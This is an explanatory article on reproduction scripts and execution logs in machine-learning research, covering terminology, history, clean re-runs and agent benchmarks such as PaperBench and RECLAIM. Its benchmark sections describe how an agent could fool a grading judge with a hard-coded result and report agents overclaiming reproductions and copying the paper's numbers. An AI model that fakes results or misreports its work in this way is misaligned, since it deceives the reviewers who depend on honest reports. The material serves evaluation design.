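# Reproduction scripts and execution logs as evidence of reproducibility in machine-learning research

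## What reproduction scripts and execution logs are, and what they are asked to show

A reproduction script is a program, started with one command, that runs every step needed to regenerate the results in a research paper. An execution log records what happened when the script ran. Machine-learning authors and AI agents that carry out research increasingly provide both with their papers. Reviewers and readers use them to check computational reproducibility, that is, whether the authors' own code and data produce the reported results again.

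Suppose a paper reports that a new image classifier labels 79.4% of a test set correctly. Someone outside the project receives a folder, one command (`bash reproduce.sh`) and a log whose last line gives an accuracy of 0.794. She copies the folder to a rented machine and runs the command. Six hours later, she might see 79.4%, 78.9% or an error about a missing file. The conclusions she can draw depend on what the folder contained, where the command ran and which claim she is checking.

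### Script, log, artifact, environment

The reproduction script is the one program the stranger runs to reproduce the paper's results. In the example, it would install the software libraries, download and resize the images, train the classifier, score it on the test set and write the table that appears in the paper. The script may call other programs, as long as the stranger doesn't have to type any other commands.

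The log records the commands, the programs' output, error messages, times, and exit codes (numbers that programs return on finishing, with zero meaning success). Many researchers already keep something close to this, because tracking tools such as TensorBoard, MLflow and Weights & Biases record training as it happens. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, propose that authors submit such records for every experiment behind a main claim and that reviewers compare them with the paper. They reason that privacy, licensing and security often prevent the release of code but seldom prevent the release of a log. However, a log only documents a finished run, while a script lets someone else run the experiment again.

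Reproduction scripts and execution logs are both artifacts. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a learned society for computing, uses the term for any digital object the authors created for a study or the experiment generated. Beyer and Winter (2025) give software tools, scripts, data and documentation as examples. In everyday use, a paper's "artifact" is the whole released bundle of code, data, instructions and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

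The environment is everything else that a run uses: the operating system, libraries, drivers, hardware and remote services. A folder can package some of this and can only describe the rest. Under the rules in CAIS's *Badges*, written for an ACM conference, authors must state the exact environment they used, down to the operating-system version and the hardware, and list the software their code depends on. Plenty of authors skip that list. Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025), in *Position*, searched 1,008 code repositories linked from papers at ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. They found a readme file in 95% of them, but one of the two usual files for listing a Python project's libraries in only 39.2%. (Some projects list their libraries in packaging files instead, so the real gap is somewhat smaller.)

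### Three words that authors use differently

Getting a result again can mean several things. The ACM distinguishes them by who does the work and with what.

| Term | Team | Experimental setup | For a computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | same | same | researchers can reliably repeat their own computation |
| Reproducibility | different | same | an independent group gets the same result with the authors' artifacts |
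| Replicability | different | different | an independent group gets the same result with artifacts it developed itself |

A researcher who runs a paper's reproduction scripts to check its results is testing reproducibility. If she instead wrote her own classifier from the description in the paper, she would be testing replicability.

Authors do not keep to these meanings, partly because the ACM changed its own definitions. Until 2020 it used "reproducibility" and "replicability" the other way round. It swapped them in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), after discussions with the National Information Standards Organization, to match usage in other sciences. The old sense is still used. The Center for Reproducible Biomedical Modeling's *What do you actually mean by reproducibility* defines reproducibility as requiring a different team and a different setup, which the ACM now calls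 replicability.

Other sources define these terms differently. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) reserves "replicability" for studies that collect new data. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024), which adapts the ACM's terms, also uses the word for new code run on the old data. The paper also reviews 101 papers published since 2017 whose authors described them as being about one of the three terms. Only 16.8% dealt mainly with whether another team can get the same results from the authors' code and data. The largest group, 19.8%, dealt with a different subject, how to tell which of several models is better.

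From here on, reproducibility means computational reproducibility, which is getting the reported results again from the authors' code and data. Independent replication means testing the same claim with newly written code, new data, or both.

"The result" may mean the number or the conclusion drawn from it. Thareja, Ruth and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed*, assess the two separately. They used an AI coding agent to rerun a benchmark study of molecular-dynamics software on ordinary processors, where the original team had used graphics processors. Nobody could expect the same timings on such different hardware, but the original conclusions about scaling held. A script can also return exactly 79.4% even though the conclusion drawn from it, for example that the new method beats all earlier ones, is false.

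### From "burn" and "build" to a single command

The practice comes from geophysics. In the mid-1980s, researchers in Jon Claerbout's seismic-imaging group at Stanford noticed that they usually could not reproduce their own computations a few months after finishing a project "without considerable agony" (Schwab et al.).

In *Electronic Documents Give Reproducible Research a New Meaning*, Claerbout and Karrenbach (1992) made a figure reproducible by putting a button in its caption that recalculated the figure from its data, parameters and programs. The button ran commands in a makefile, a list of rules for building files from other files. To check a whole document, someone issued a "burn" command to delete the reproducible figures, searched for any that remained, issued a "build" command, and checked whether the original figures had come back. They wrote that this no longer took an expert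 and that "a clerk can do it".

Burning a figure, or deleting it before the build, forces the computation to run again. A makefile rebuilds a figure only if it is absent or older than the files it derives from, so the build command would leave last month's figure in place if it looked current. The group also labelled what it could not rebuild. In one progress report with 18 authors and 246 illustrations, somewhat more than half were reproducible, and most of the others were line drawings. Schwab, Karrenbach and Claerbout, in *Reproducible electronic documents*, later reduced the routine to four standard commands (burn, build, view and clean) and remarked that authors often benefited more than readers.

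Buckheit and Donoho (1995), in *WaveLab and Reproducible Research*, applied the idea to wavelet analysis, a family of signal- and image-processing methods. Their free software library had a directory for each of their articles, with scripts that generated all of that article's figures from scratch. They condensed Claerbout's view into the slogan that an article about computational science is "merely advertising of the scholarship", and that the scholarship itself is the software environment together with the instructions that produced the figures. They disagreed, however, with his description of the extra work as little more than systematic filing, which they thought "grossly understates" it.

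Standards proposed in 2021 for machine learning in the life sciences have three tiers. Bronze requires authors to publish their data, trained models and code. Silver also requires that a user can install all the necessary software with one command, that the authors document the order of the scripts and the machine they used, and that they make the random parts of the analysis deterministic. Gold, the highest tier, requires that one command regenerate the entire analysis, from downloading the data to drawing the figures. The scale tracks how much time a stranger would need to reproduce an analysis, from "forever" down to zero, rather than whether the analysis is correct, so an analysis can reach gold and still be wrong.

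### Why one command

A readme with twelve numbered steps doesn't do the same job as a script, because a person has to carry out the steps and can choose wrongly or slip at any of them. CAIS bans redundant manual steps, such as typing the same setting in several places, because they lead to errors. secartifacts, a site with guidance on evaluating research artifacts, mentions complex manual steps among the reasons artifacts miss the badges that conferences award for passing evaluation.

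A script also fixes the order of the steps. Thareja and colleagues found that their agent was good at setting up machines and debugging but struggled where the original researchers had left no clearly defined workflow. In those cases, people had to work out the order of the analyses and what data each one needed.

A script also preserves settings that the author may forget, because it can't draw a picture without them. Buckheit and Donoho describe a researcher who left the settings for a published picture out of the paper because nobody could remember them. Attempts to reconstruct the picture had produced only ugly ones. Buckheit and Donoho acknowledge that the story merges two true incidents.

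Finally, running a script can expose omissions that readers miss in a written description. A vague description of a method may go unnoticed for years, but a script with a missing step stops, or prints 71.2 where the paper has 79.4. PaperBench, OpenAI's test of whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning papers, requires a `reproduce.sh` from every agent. However, a script could print "79.4" without running the experiment. Because "merely producing the right output is not enough", CAIS also requires documentation that lets researchers see that the scripts correspond to the claims.

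### How much a pass is worth

A pass supports a claim only to the extent that a pass would have been less likely had the claim been false. Written as a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(pass | claim true) / P(pass | claim false)

The odds someone should give the claim after the run are the odds they gave it before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The strength of the evidence depends only on this ratio, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* explains, so 0.8 against 0.05 is exactly as strong as 0.08 against 0.005.

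Back to the stranger and her rented machine. All the probabilities that follow are invented. Let the claim be that the released code is complete. If it is, her run passes with probability 0.8 (short of 1, because a download server may be down or a driver may misbehave). If something is missing, a pass is unlikely but possible, say 0.05, since the machine may happen to have the missing library already. Then

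LR = 0.8 / 0.05 = 16

and if she had thought the matter a toss-up, she should now put the odds at 16 to 1, or about 94%. A failed run would have told her something as well. Its ratio is 0.2 / 0.95, about 0.21, which takes even odds down to roughly 17%.

Now let the claim be that the test data did not leak. Data leakage means that information reached the model in training that it would not have in real use, for instance because some test images were also among the training images, and it inflates the test score. The same code and data leak again on every run, and the accuracy comes out at 79.4% as before. So the run passes with probability 0.8 if there was no leak and with probability 0.8 if there was:

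LR = 0.8 / 0.8 = 1

A reader who runs the script learns nothing about leakage, no matter how many times she runs it. Hicsonmez and colleagues concede that logs have a similar limit. In their view, logs link the reported numbers to real training runs but do not fully prevent leakage.

Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, disputes that a ratio of this kind measures evidence. She holds that data support a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that would probably have exposed its flaws if it had any. A likelihood ratio can be very large without such a test, for example when it compares the claim with a weak alternative. Seeing one white swan strongly favors "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but does almost nothing to rule out other percentages. Similarly, a pass may strongly favor "the authors ran this code" over "the authors made the number up" without counting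 against "they ran this code, with test images in the training set".

We can compare the claim with its plain denial, as in the two calculations above. But "the code is incomplete" covers a missing file, a forgotten step and a stored answer that the script merely prints, and scripts with these faults would pass at very different rates. The figure of 0.05 is an average over them, weighted by how common each one is, and reasonable people will disagree about the weights. Strict likelihoodists, who accept only objectively fixed probabilities, would not assign this number at all. Stating it does make the disagreement explicit. The ratio of 1 for leakage needs no exact figure, because a leak does not change the chance of a pass.

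Mayo's other objection is about selection. Suppose training varies from run to run and the claim is that the method usually scores about 79.4%. A single run lands near that figure with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false, which again gives a ratio of 16. But an author may train ten times and submit only a log that matches. The chance of getting at least one such log is about 0.40 (1 − 0.95¹⁰) if the claim is false and almost 1 if it is true, so the ratio falls to about 2.5. The formula still works if "pass" means "the author found a matching run in ten attempts", but the stranger would have to know about the other nine runs, and the log she received may not record them.

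The ratio also depends on where the command runs. Incomplete code might pass six times in ten on the author's laptop, where files from earlier work remain, but only one time in twenty on a fresh machine. If complete code passes eight times in ten on the laptop, the ratio there is 0.8 to 0.6, or about 1.3.

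## Re-running the script on a clean machine

A clean re-run removes the leftover files that make a successful run on the author's laptop weak evidence. The evaluator freezes the submission, copies it to a fresh machine, runs the script under a time limit, captures the log, collects the files the run created, and grades them.

### From frozen folder to grade

Freezing a submission determines which files are part of it. In PaperBench, the agent submits a repository managed by git, a program that records versions of files, and the committed files may not exceed 1 GB. The evaluators then run `git clean -fd`, which deletes files the agent never committed, so a processed dataset left in the folder isn't copied along with the code. However, the command doesn't delete files on the repository's ignore list or undo uncommitted edits to files that git already tracks. Cloning one named commit onto the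 new machine avoids both problems.

Authors can also publish a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. *Rózsa* (2026), which presents a program for equational reasoning, gives a hash for the program because the version label inside the file is out of date. In *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026), the author has to generate the reproduction script before computing the hashes so that the record includes the script's own hash.

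*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu et al., 2026) tests whether AI agents can reproduce experiments from physics, chemistry, biology and robotics. After an agent finishes, the evaluator deletes all generated outputs, refreshes the container (a packaged software environment), restores only the agent's submission and runs `reproduce.sh`. The experts who built the tasks had to test their own reference solutions the same way, to catch "stale state, undeclared files, or hidden setup".

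Wu and colleagues also cut the outbound network during the replay, so a script can't download the answer. Their scripts can run offline because the containers already hold the simulators and the data. A script like PaperBench's sample, which installs Python over the network, would fail at its first line without a connection.

Some checks don't run the code. *Scientist World* (2026) uses a "packager" agent that inspects paths and queries servers to check whether the download links still work, without fetching the files. This finds dead links in seconds, but it doesn't show whether a link leads to the right dataset or whether the code runs with the downloaded data.

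The time limit caps the compute used and ensures that a program that hangs is recorded as a failure. The evaluator, rather than the author, should capture the log. Wu and colleagues record the exit status, timing and source hashes independently of the agent's report, so an agent can't improve the record by describing its run favorably. Finally, the evaluator compares the paper with only the files that this run created or changed, which excludes any older results table.

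### A short script, line by line

For the image classifier that scored 79.4%, the script might look like this:

```bash
#!/usr/bin/env bash
set -euo pipefail                  # stop on error
source ./paper.env                 # defines DATA_URL and DATA_SHA256
rm -rf .venv data results          # delete anything left from before
mkdir data results

apt-get update                     # install pinned packages
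apt-get install -y python3-venv curl
python3 -m venv .venv
.venv/bin/pip install --require-hashes -r requirements.txt

curl -fL -o data/images.tar "$DATA_URL"                 # fetch the data
echo "$DATA_SHA256  data/images.tar" | sha256sum --check   # check its hash
tar -xf data/images.tar -C data
.venv/bin/python resize.py data

.venv/bin/python train.py --data data --seed 0 --out results/model.pt
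.venv/bin/python evaluate.py results/model.pt --out results/metrics.json
.venv/bin/python make_table.py results/metrics.json --out results/table.md
```

The `set` line changes how bash, the program that runs the script, treats errors. With `-e`, bash stops at the first command that fails, and with `-u` it stops if the script uses an undefined variable, such as a misspelled `DATA_URL`. The `rm` line does the same job as Claerbout's "burn" command.

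The option `--require-hashes` makes the installer accept only Python packages whose hashes match those the authors listed. Without the `-f` option, `curl` would save a server's "not found" page as `images.tar` and report success. The hash check on the next line would also catch that error, as well as a truncated file or a dataset that its owner has changed without notice, but it can't show whether the original data were any good.

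The last line builds the table from the file that `evaluate.py` wrote, so nobody retypes a number.

Larger projects split up these jobs. The layout in *ReproBridge* (2026) has one folder for installation and data scripts, another for launching experiments, a written guide, and a `verify.sh` script that checks the package.

### A crash that looks like a success

Bash treats any nonzero exit code as a failure. A Python program that stops on an unhandled error returns 1. A code of 127 means that bash couldn't find the command, 124 means that the `timeout` utility stopped it for running too long, and 137 means that something forcibly killed it, often because the machine ran out of memory.

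Suppose the author wants to watch the training output and save it as well, and writes:

```bash
python train.py | tee reproduce.log
```

The vertical bar sends the output of `train.py` to `tee`, which displays it and writes it to a file. Two hours in, the graphics card runs out of memory and `train.py` exits with code 1. But `tee` has copied everything it received, so it exits with 0. By default, Bash uses the exit code of the last program in such a chain, so the line returns 0 and `set -e` alone does not stop the script.

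`reproduce.log` ends after epoch 31 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and doesn't contain the error message. The pipe (`|`) sends only ordinary output to `tee`, while Python writes error messages to a separate channel, standard error.

The outcome then depends on what is in the folder. If `train.py` saves the model after every epoch, `evaluate.py` loads a half-trained model and the table shows, say, 71.2%. The stranger would conclude that the result doesn't reproduce, when the run never finished. If the authors had committed their finished model under the same file name, and the script had no `rm` line, the table would show 79.4% and she would record a pass.

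Two changes fix it:

```bash
set -eo pipefail
python train.py 2>&1 | tee reproduce.log
```

With `pipefail`, the pipeline returns the exit code of the last program in it that failed, here 1, and the script stops. The `2>&1` sends the error messages to the log.

PaperBench's instructions to agents contain a toy script with a related weakness. It counts the letter "r" in "strawberry", then prints a message that the count is in `output.csv`. It has no stop-on-error line, so if the counting program crashed, the script would still print the message and exit with 0, because printing the message succeeded. Even a well-written script can return 0 after a failure if one of its programs catches its own error and continues. An exit code of zero is therefore only a minimum requirement, and the evaluator still has to check what the run produced.

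### PaperBench in detail

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest specification of a clean re-run. An agent receives a machine-learning paper and must write code for its experiments from scratch, without using the authors' code. The team found 10 violations of this rule in 646 runs and scored them zero. The agent therefore attempts an independent replication, and the re-run checks whether the agent's submission is computationally reproducible.

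The test uses 20 papers that ICML 2024 selected for talks or spotlights. For each paper, the team and one of the paper's authors wrote a rubric, a tree of requirements that ends in small pass-or-fail items. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these items in total. The replication score is the weighted share of items that pass.

When the agent's time is up, the evaluators copy its submission to a fresh virtual machine with Ubuntu 24.04 and an A10, a mid-range graphics processor. They run `reproduce.sh` there, which generates the result files and a `reproduce.log`. A language model then judges each item separately. What it gets to see depends on the type of requirement:

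| | Code development | Execution | Result match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the code a correct implementation? | Did running the script carry this step out? | Do the results agree with the paper? |
| Readme and documentation | yes | yes | yes |
| Source code | yes | yes | no |
| `reproduce.sh` | yes | yes | yes |
| `reproduce.log` | no | yes | yes |
| Files the run created or changed | no | no | yes |

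A submission without a `reproduce.sh` gets zero on every execution and result-match item. Starace and colleagues point out that result-match items alone would define a replication, but they added code-development and execution items to give partial credit. The rubrics contain 3,674 code-development items, 4,076 execution items and only 566 result-match items, about 7% of the total. The items are weighted, so these counts aren't shares of the score, but a submission can collect a lot of credit without reproducing any results.

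The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, agrees fairly well with human graders but makes mistakes. Its F1 score against human grades (a combined measure of missed passes and false passes, where 1 is perfect) was 0.83 overall, 0.94 on result match and 0.72 on code development. Grading one submission with o3-mini cost about $66, whereas a human expert needed tens of hours.

Starace and colleagues told agents that the script could run for up to seven days, but stopped scripts at 12 hours. No script needed that long, and the average run took 5.5 minutes. One graphics processor probably couldn't repeat the main experiments of most ICML papers in 5.5 minutes, so presumably many scripts crashed early or trained very little.

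Because the full procedure is expensive, the team also released PaperBench Code-Dev, a variant that grades the code without running it. This cuts grading costs by about 85%. But for o1, the only model for which they report the comparison, scores with and without execution had a correlation of only 0.48, so the code-only score accounts for about 23% of the variation in the full score. Code that looks right often doesn't run. In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) had agents fill in functions missing from published research code, and the agents' first attempt crashed 69.4% of the time.

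Later work has still used the cheaper variant, Code-Dev. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), for instance, reports results on a subset of it, so readers may need to check whether a "PaperBench score" involved running any code.

### Does a separate run expose hard-coded results?

Starace and colleagues argue that running the script separately makes the results more credible, because graders can tell its outputs from results that the agent hard-coded beforehand. This is right for stored output files, since the judge sees only data files modified after the run started when it grades result match. If the agent saved a `table.csv` the day before and the script doesn't change it, the judge won't see it.

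The argument fails when the number is hard-coded. Suppose `make_table.py` contains the line `accuracy = 0.794` and writes that value to the table. The script runs without error on the clean machine and produces a new file with the right number. A line that copies an old `table.csv` to a new name works equally well, since the copy gets a fresh timestamp. The judge could spot either trick in `reproduce.sh`, but it can't spot them in `make_table.py` because it doesn't see source code when it grades result match.

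The judge sees source code when grading the other two types of item, so a submission consisting of one constant would fail those. A less crude fake could pass them, because the judge grades each item on its own. An agent could write a respectable `train.py`, let it run for a few minutes, and have `make_table.py` ignore the outcome. The code-development items could then pass because the training code is correct, and the result-match items could pass because the reported number is correct. In large submissions the judge might never open `make_table.py`, since it reads at most the ten files it ranks as most relevant to the item.

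There is little sign that agents gained from copying the paper's numbers in 2025. No agent averaged above 1.4% on result match, and wholesale copying should have scored far higher. Starace and colleagues write that they can't rule out loopholes, and they would like others to test the judge with adversarial submissions.

Later designs close part of the gap. Kim and colleagues delete the numerical results from the paper before the agent reads it, so the agent can't copy them. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, black out the figure the agent must reproduce and let the judge read and rerun all the code. Wu and colleagues give credit for a reported quantity only if the replay produced both the raw output and the analysis that derives the quantity from it.

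### Scores in 2025 and now

The best agent in the main 2025 experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, or 24.4% in a setup that kept it from stopping early. For comparison, the team recruited eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning. On three papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1.

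The scores by item type are more informative than the totals. By weight, the humans passed 72.4% of the code-development items, 20.4% of the execution items and 8.9% of the result-match items. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 35.4%, 1.8% and 0.7% across all 20 papers. Skilled people with 48 hours rarely got matching results out of their scripts, so a low score mostly reflects unfinished work and is not evidence that the original papers were wrong.

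Scores have risen since. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 33.73% for AiScientist, a team of agents that keep their plans, logs and results in shared files, and 29.45% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.5. In *CLEAR*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) get 29.87% by turning each paper into a structured specification before writing code, at an average cost of $7.91 per paper.

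These figures aren't strictly comparable with those of 2025, because Chen and colleagues gave agents 24 hours and a different graphics processor, and used a newer judge. I would also be wary of gaps of three or four points, because Starace and colleagues saw large swings between runs on the same paper (one agent scored 68%, 54% and 14%) and advised repeating the test. A full evaluation costs Chen and colleagues about $832, which limits how often anyone repeats it.

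In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, which includes the newest models, GPT-6 Astra has the highest average score, 59.08%, but it exceeds 90%, the threshold for a full reproduction, on only 13 of 93 tasks. It earns 69.35% of the credit for execution and 52.76% of the credit for validation, which covers the analysis and whether the evidence supports the paper's claim. The subjects and rubrics differ from PaperBench's, so the two sets of scores don't establish a trend, but getting the experiment to run is no longer the step where nearly every attempt fails.

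### Work that takes longer than the limit

A 12-hour limit leaves enough time for the stranger's six-hour run, but not for retraining a model that took three weeks to train. Starace and colleagues partly avoided this problem by leaving out papers that need several machines at once. Wu and colleagues limited the agent's work to between 4 and 72 hours, depending on the task, and chose experiments that could finish within the available resources. Anyone who has to check a particular paper can't select experiments this way, and must check only part of the paper if the full run would exceed their resources.

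One way is to run a smaller experiment. Falck and colleagues give agents 60 minutes and a seventh of a graphics processor, and ask for the most faithful scaled-down version if the original experiment won't fit. Their judge rewards a sensible reduction. A smaller run can support a qualitative claim, such as that one method beats another, as long as the ranking doesn't change with scale, but it can't confirm the 79.4%.

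Kim and colleagues handle shortened runs more strictly. For some experiments, they use fewer training steps and check that the shorter version still distinguishes correct code from incorrect code. They then compare the agent's result with the original code's result under the same command, allowing a relative difference of 5%.

Authors could make a partial run checkable with little effort by logging the accuracy after every epoch. A stranger re-running the script could then stop at epoch 15 and compare her accuracy with the logged value for that epoch. She should interrupt the full run rather than configure a 15-epoch one, because many training programs lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) on a schedule that depends on the planned length. A run planned for 15 epochs could differ from the log even if nothing is wrong.

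The second option is to start from a released checkpoint, a saved copy of the trained weights. The script skips `train.py`, loads the authors' model and evaluates it, perhaps in 20 minutes. A pass is good evidence that this file scores 79.4% with this evaluation code, but no evidence that the training described in the paper produced the file. The checkpoint would score 79.4% even if the authors had trained it for twice as long as they reported, so the likelihood ratio for the claim about training is 1.

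Last-mile reproduction, which recomputes the final tables from stored intermediate data, takes even less computation. *Rózsa* comes with a script that recalculates the reported statistics from saved records without running the solver. This can expose an arithmetic slip or a table the authors forgot to update, but it does not check the records themselves. *XScientist* (2026) provides commands that check saved evidence against its hashes, and distinguishes this from re-running the full computation. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the file since its author computed the hash.

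All of these are reasonable, provided the reader can tell which numbers the run recomputed. *PEN-STACK* (2026), on software for designing genomes, makes this clear. Its script recomputes two correlations and fails if they drift from the stored values. Two secondary figures need data too bulky or awkward to include, so the script prints them from a stored file and labels them as frozen. *ReproBridge* puts the same information in its written guide, which ends with a section on what the package does not cover. In one example, the guide lists an experiment as uncovered because the original authors never released its datasets or the code that connects to them.

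## Tracing reported numbers through the execution log

A detailed log lets a reader check which numbers a run computed. She starts with a number in the paper, finds the command that produced it, and then finds the model, data and code that the command used. This chain is the number's provenance. If the log contains only what the programs printed, she may not get past finding the command.

### What a log should record

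| Entry | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| Command | which program ran and with which options |
| Code version | whether the released code is the code that ran |
| Configuration | whether the settings match those in the paper |
| Random seed | which of several training runs this was |
| Data hash | whether the program read the released data, and which part of it |
| Hashes of files written | whether the next step used this step's output |
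| Hardware | whether the speed and memory use are plausible |
| Metrics over time | whether training progressed towards the final value, and where a partial re-run should be |
| Exit code | whether the program stopped with an error |
| Duration | whether the run lasted long enough to do the work |

A reader can also check log entries against one another. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether AI agents can reproduce recent machine-learning results, includes part of a log in which an agent counts the men and women that an image generator draws for prompts such as "sommelier". The command took 497 seconds by the log's clock, and the graphics processor's meter recorded 0.1359 hours, or 489 seconds. Each prompt took 27 to 29 seconds, so the 17 prompts in the output file should have taken about eight minutes, which is consistent with both figures. The exit code is 0,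 meaning the command reported no error, but the output file covers only 17 of the 30 prompts the agent needed.

A configuration entry can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with it. TAMI, a method for predicting links in networks that change over time, has a setting called gamma, which is set to 0.9 in the paper. The released training script has a gamma option that defaults to 0.9, but it never passes the value to the part of the model that uses it. That part uses 0.5 instead, without raising an error. A log of the script's options would therefore show 0.9 for a model that trained at 0.5. One of the agents in RECLAIM noticed this by reading the code. After the fix, its five training runs averaged 98.90% on the paper's measure, against 98.89% in the paper. Logging a setting from the built model is safer than logging what the user typed.

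### Following one table entry back

Take the image classifier again. The paper's table shows 79.4%, and the log (invented, like the classifier) contains these lines:

```
[train]     commit 4e1c9d2, no uncommitted changes
            .venv/bin/python train.py --data data --seed 0 --out results/model.pt
            epoch 90 of 90, training loss 0.41
            wrote results/model.pt, sha256 9b07e1...
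            exit 0, 5 h 12 min, 1 x A10

[evaluate]  commit 4e1c9d2, no uncommitted changes
            .venv/bin/python evaluate.py results/model.pt --out results/metrics.json
            read results/model.pt, sha256 9b07e1...
            read data/test.csv, sha256 51fa3c..., 5000 images
            3970 correct, accuracy 0.7940
            exit 0, 19 min, 1 x A10
```

The table script takes its number from `metrics.json`, which the evaluation command wrote. The arithmetic is right, since 3,970 out of 5,000 is 0.794. The evaluated model has the same hash as the model that training wrote, so the score belongs to the model trained with seed 0 from commit 4e1c9d2. The data line shows that the program scored the test images.

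Without the hash, the evaluation lines would identify the model only by its filename, `results/model.pt`. If the authors trained again with seed 1, the new model would have replaced the old one under the same name, and the reader could not tell which of them scored 79.4%.

Without the line about `test.csv`, the log wouldn't show which data split was scored, because the command doesn't name one. `evaluate.py` might have scored the validation images, which the authors used to choose their settings and on which the model will tend to score higher. If there are 4,000 validation images, 3,176 correct answers would also give 0.7940. Without the commit, a reader can trace the number only to a program that the authors may have edited since the run.

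Real releases have similar problems. The current code for TabDPT, a model for data in tables, loads a later checkpoint than the one in the paper, so an agent in RECLAIM had to go back to version 1.1.14, the last release that both loads the paper's checkpoint and includes its evaluation script. The script crashed on five datasets with more than ten classes. After repairing it, the agent reproduced all four values in the paper's table to within 0.002. Algorise, a participant in a public reproduction challenge, reproduced the core claim of a paper on finding software bugs but found that the released files included an out-of-date ablation table (results with parts of the method removed).

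Often a reported number can't be traced to any code. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI system to look for the code behind the results in 100 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these papers, 87 had released code. For only 8% of papers, the system found code that produces every result it tried to trace. It also reported 609 discrepancies between papers and code, with a median of seven per paper. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these and judged 1.7% to be incorrect, or 10% if trivial findings count as well. The discrepancies were therefore mostly real, but the check didn't measure how often the system overlooked existing code, so the true share of fully traceable papers may be higher than 8%.

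### Who recorded the run

When an author supplies a log, readers must trust that it came from a real run and that nobody changed it afterwards, because authors (or their agents) can fabricate logs. A log that the checker captures on her own machine doesn't depend on the author's honesty, but it records a different run, so it can't show what happened on the author's machine.

The author's log and a re-run work best together. If a partial re-run matches the log for 15 epochs, the checker has some reason to trust the other 75. For a three-week training run that nobody will repeat, the author's log may be the only record.

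It also matters who can edit the log. In RECLAIM, the program that runs the agent records every command and its result, which makes the log seem independent of the agent. But the program stores the log in a folder that the agent can edit, and Salunkhe and colleagues added no check that would detect a change. They acknowledge this and instruct their auditor to treat everything in the folder as unverified claims. Keeping a second copy where the agent can't edit it would be a simpler way to detect changes.

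### RECLAIM: 128 claims of success, 73 confirmed

Salunkhe and colleagues took 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each, before any agent started, they fixed one result to reproduce, what would count as success, and a limit on computing time. They chose the result from the experiment that needs the least computing while still supporting the paper's central claim. For 62 papers, the agent succeeds if its result falls within the paper's own stated tolerance or, if there is none, within 5% of the reported number. One paper reports an accuracy of 79.42% on satellite images, and under the 5% rule anything from about 75.4% to 83.4% would count. For most of the other papers, the agent must beat a baseline or clear a threshold.

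The papers fall into three levels, depending on what was released with them. "Run" papers come with code, data and trained weights. "Retrain" papers lack the weights, so the agent has to train the model first. "Reimplement" papers have no code, so the agent has to write it from the description. Four agents tried each paper once, for a total of 400 attempts. Each agent received the paper, links to the released material and the target value, but not the exact configuration that produces that value. At the end, the agent had to file a report citing evidence for every measurement.

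The auditor, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, traces each reported number to the command that produced it and checks the data split and scale against the fixed target. If the log leaves doubt, the auditor writes its own scoring script and recomputes the metric from the agent's saved outputs. It never reruns the experiment. Each attempt gets a score from 0 to 10, and 8 or more counts as a reproduction. A serious breach, such as reporting a number copied from the paper, reduces the score to zero. Breaches zeroed the scores of 53 attempts.

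| Agent | Run (34 papers) | Retrain (33) | Reimplement (33) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 27% | 12% | 27% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 26% | 27% | 15% | 23% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15% | 18% | 6% | 13% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9% | 15% | 6% | 10% |

The best rates were 41% at the Run level, 27% at Retrain and 15% at Reimplement. With one attempt per agent and paper, the small gaps in this table are weak evidence of real differences. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the drop from Run to Reimplement is statistically clear, but the drop from Run to Retrain isn't.

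The agents claimed 128 reproductions and the audit confirmed 73, but some of those 73 were not among the 128 claimed, because the agents erred in both directions. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes and the auditor confirmed 10, so at least 33 of its claims were false. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and the auditor confirmed 27, so it had at least eight successes that it didn't claim. An agent's own verdict is therefore a poor guide to whether it has overstated or understated its successes.

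The auditor also makes mistakes. Three people split the grading of the 396 attempts that got started, without seeing the auditor's scores. Measured against their grades, the auditor's "reproduced" verdicts had an F1 score of 0.82. If the graders confirmed about as many attempts as the auditor did, they rejected roughly 13 of the 73 reproductions it confirmed, and it wrongly rejected about as many others. Each attempt had only one grader, so it's unclear how often two people would have agreed.

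#### How the attempts failed

In 76 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but got a result outside the tolerance. Nobody repeated these experiments by hand on the same machines, so Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell whether the agent made a mistake, the result varies from run to run, or the paper is wrong.

In another 63 cases, the agent wrote its own version of part of the method and never checked it against a number in the paper. One agent rebuilt a paper's baseline and got 54.2%, where the paper reports 61.4%. It printed both numbers side by side and continued. By then, its version of the full method had reached 40.8%, against a target of 65.9%. The agents that successfully rebuilt a method compared the rebuilt part with a published number before spending computing time on it.

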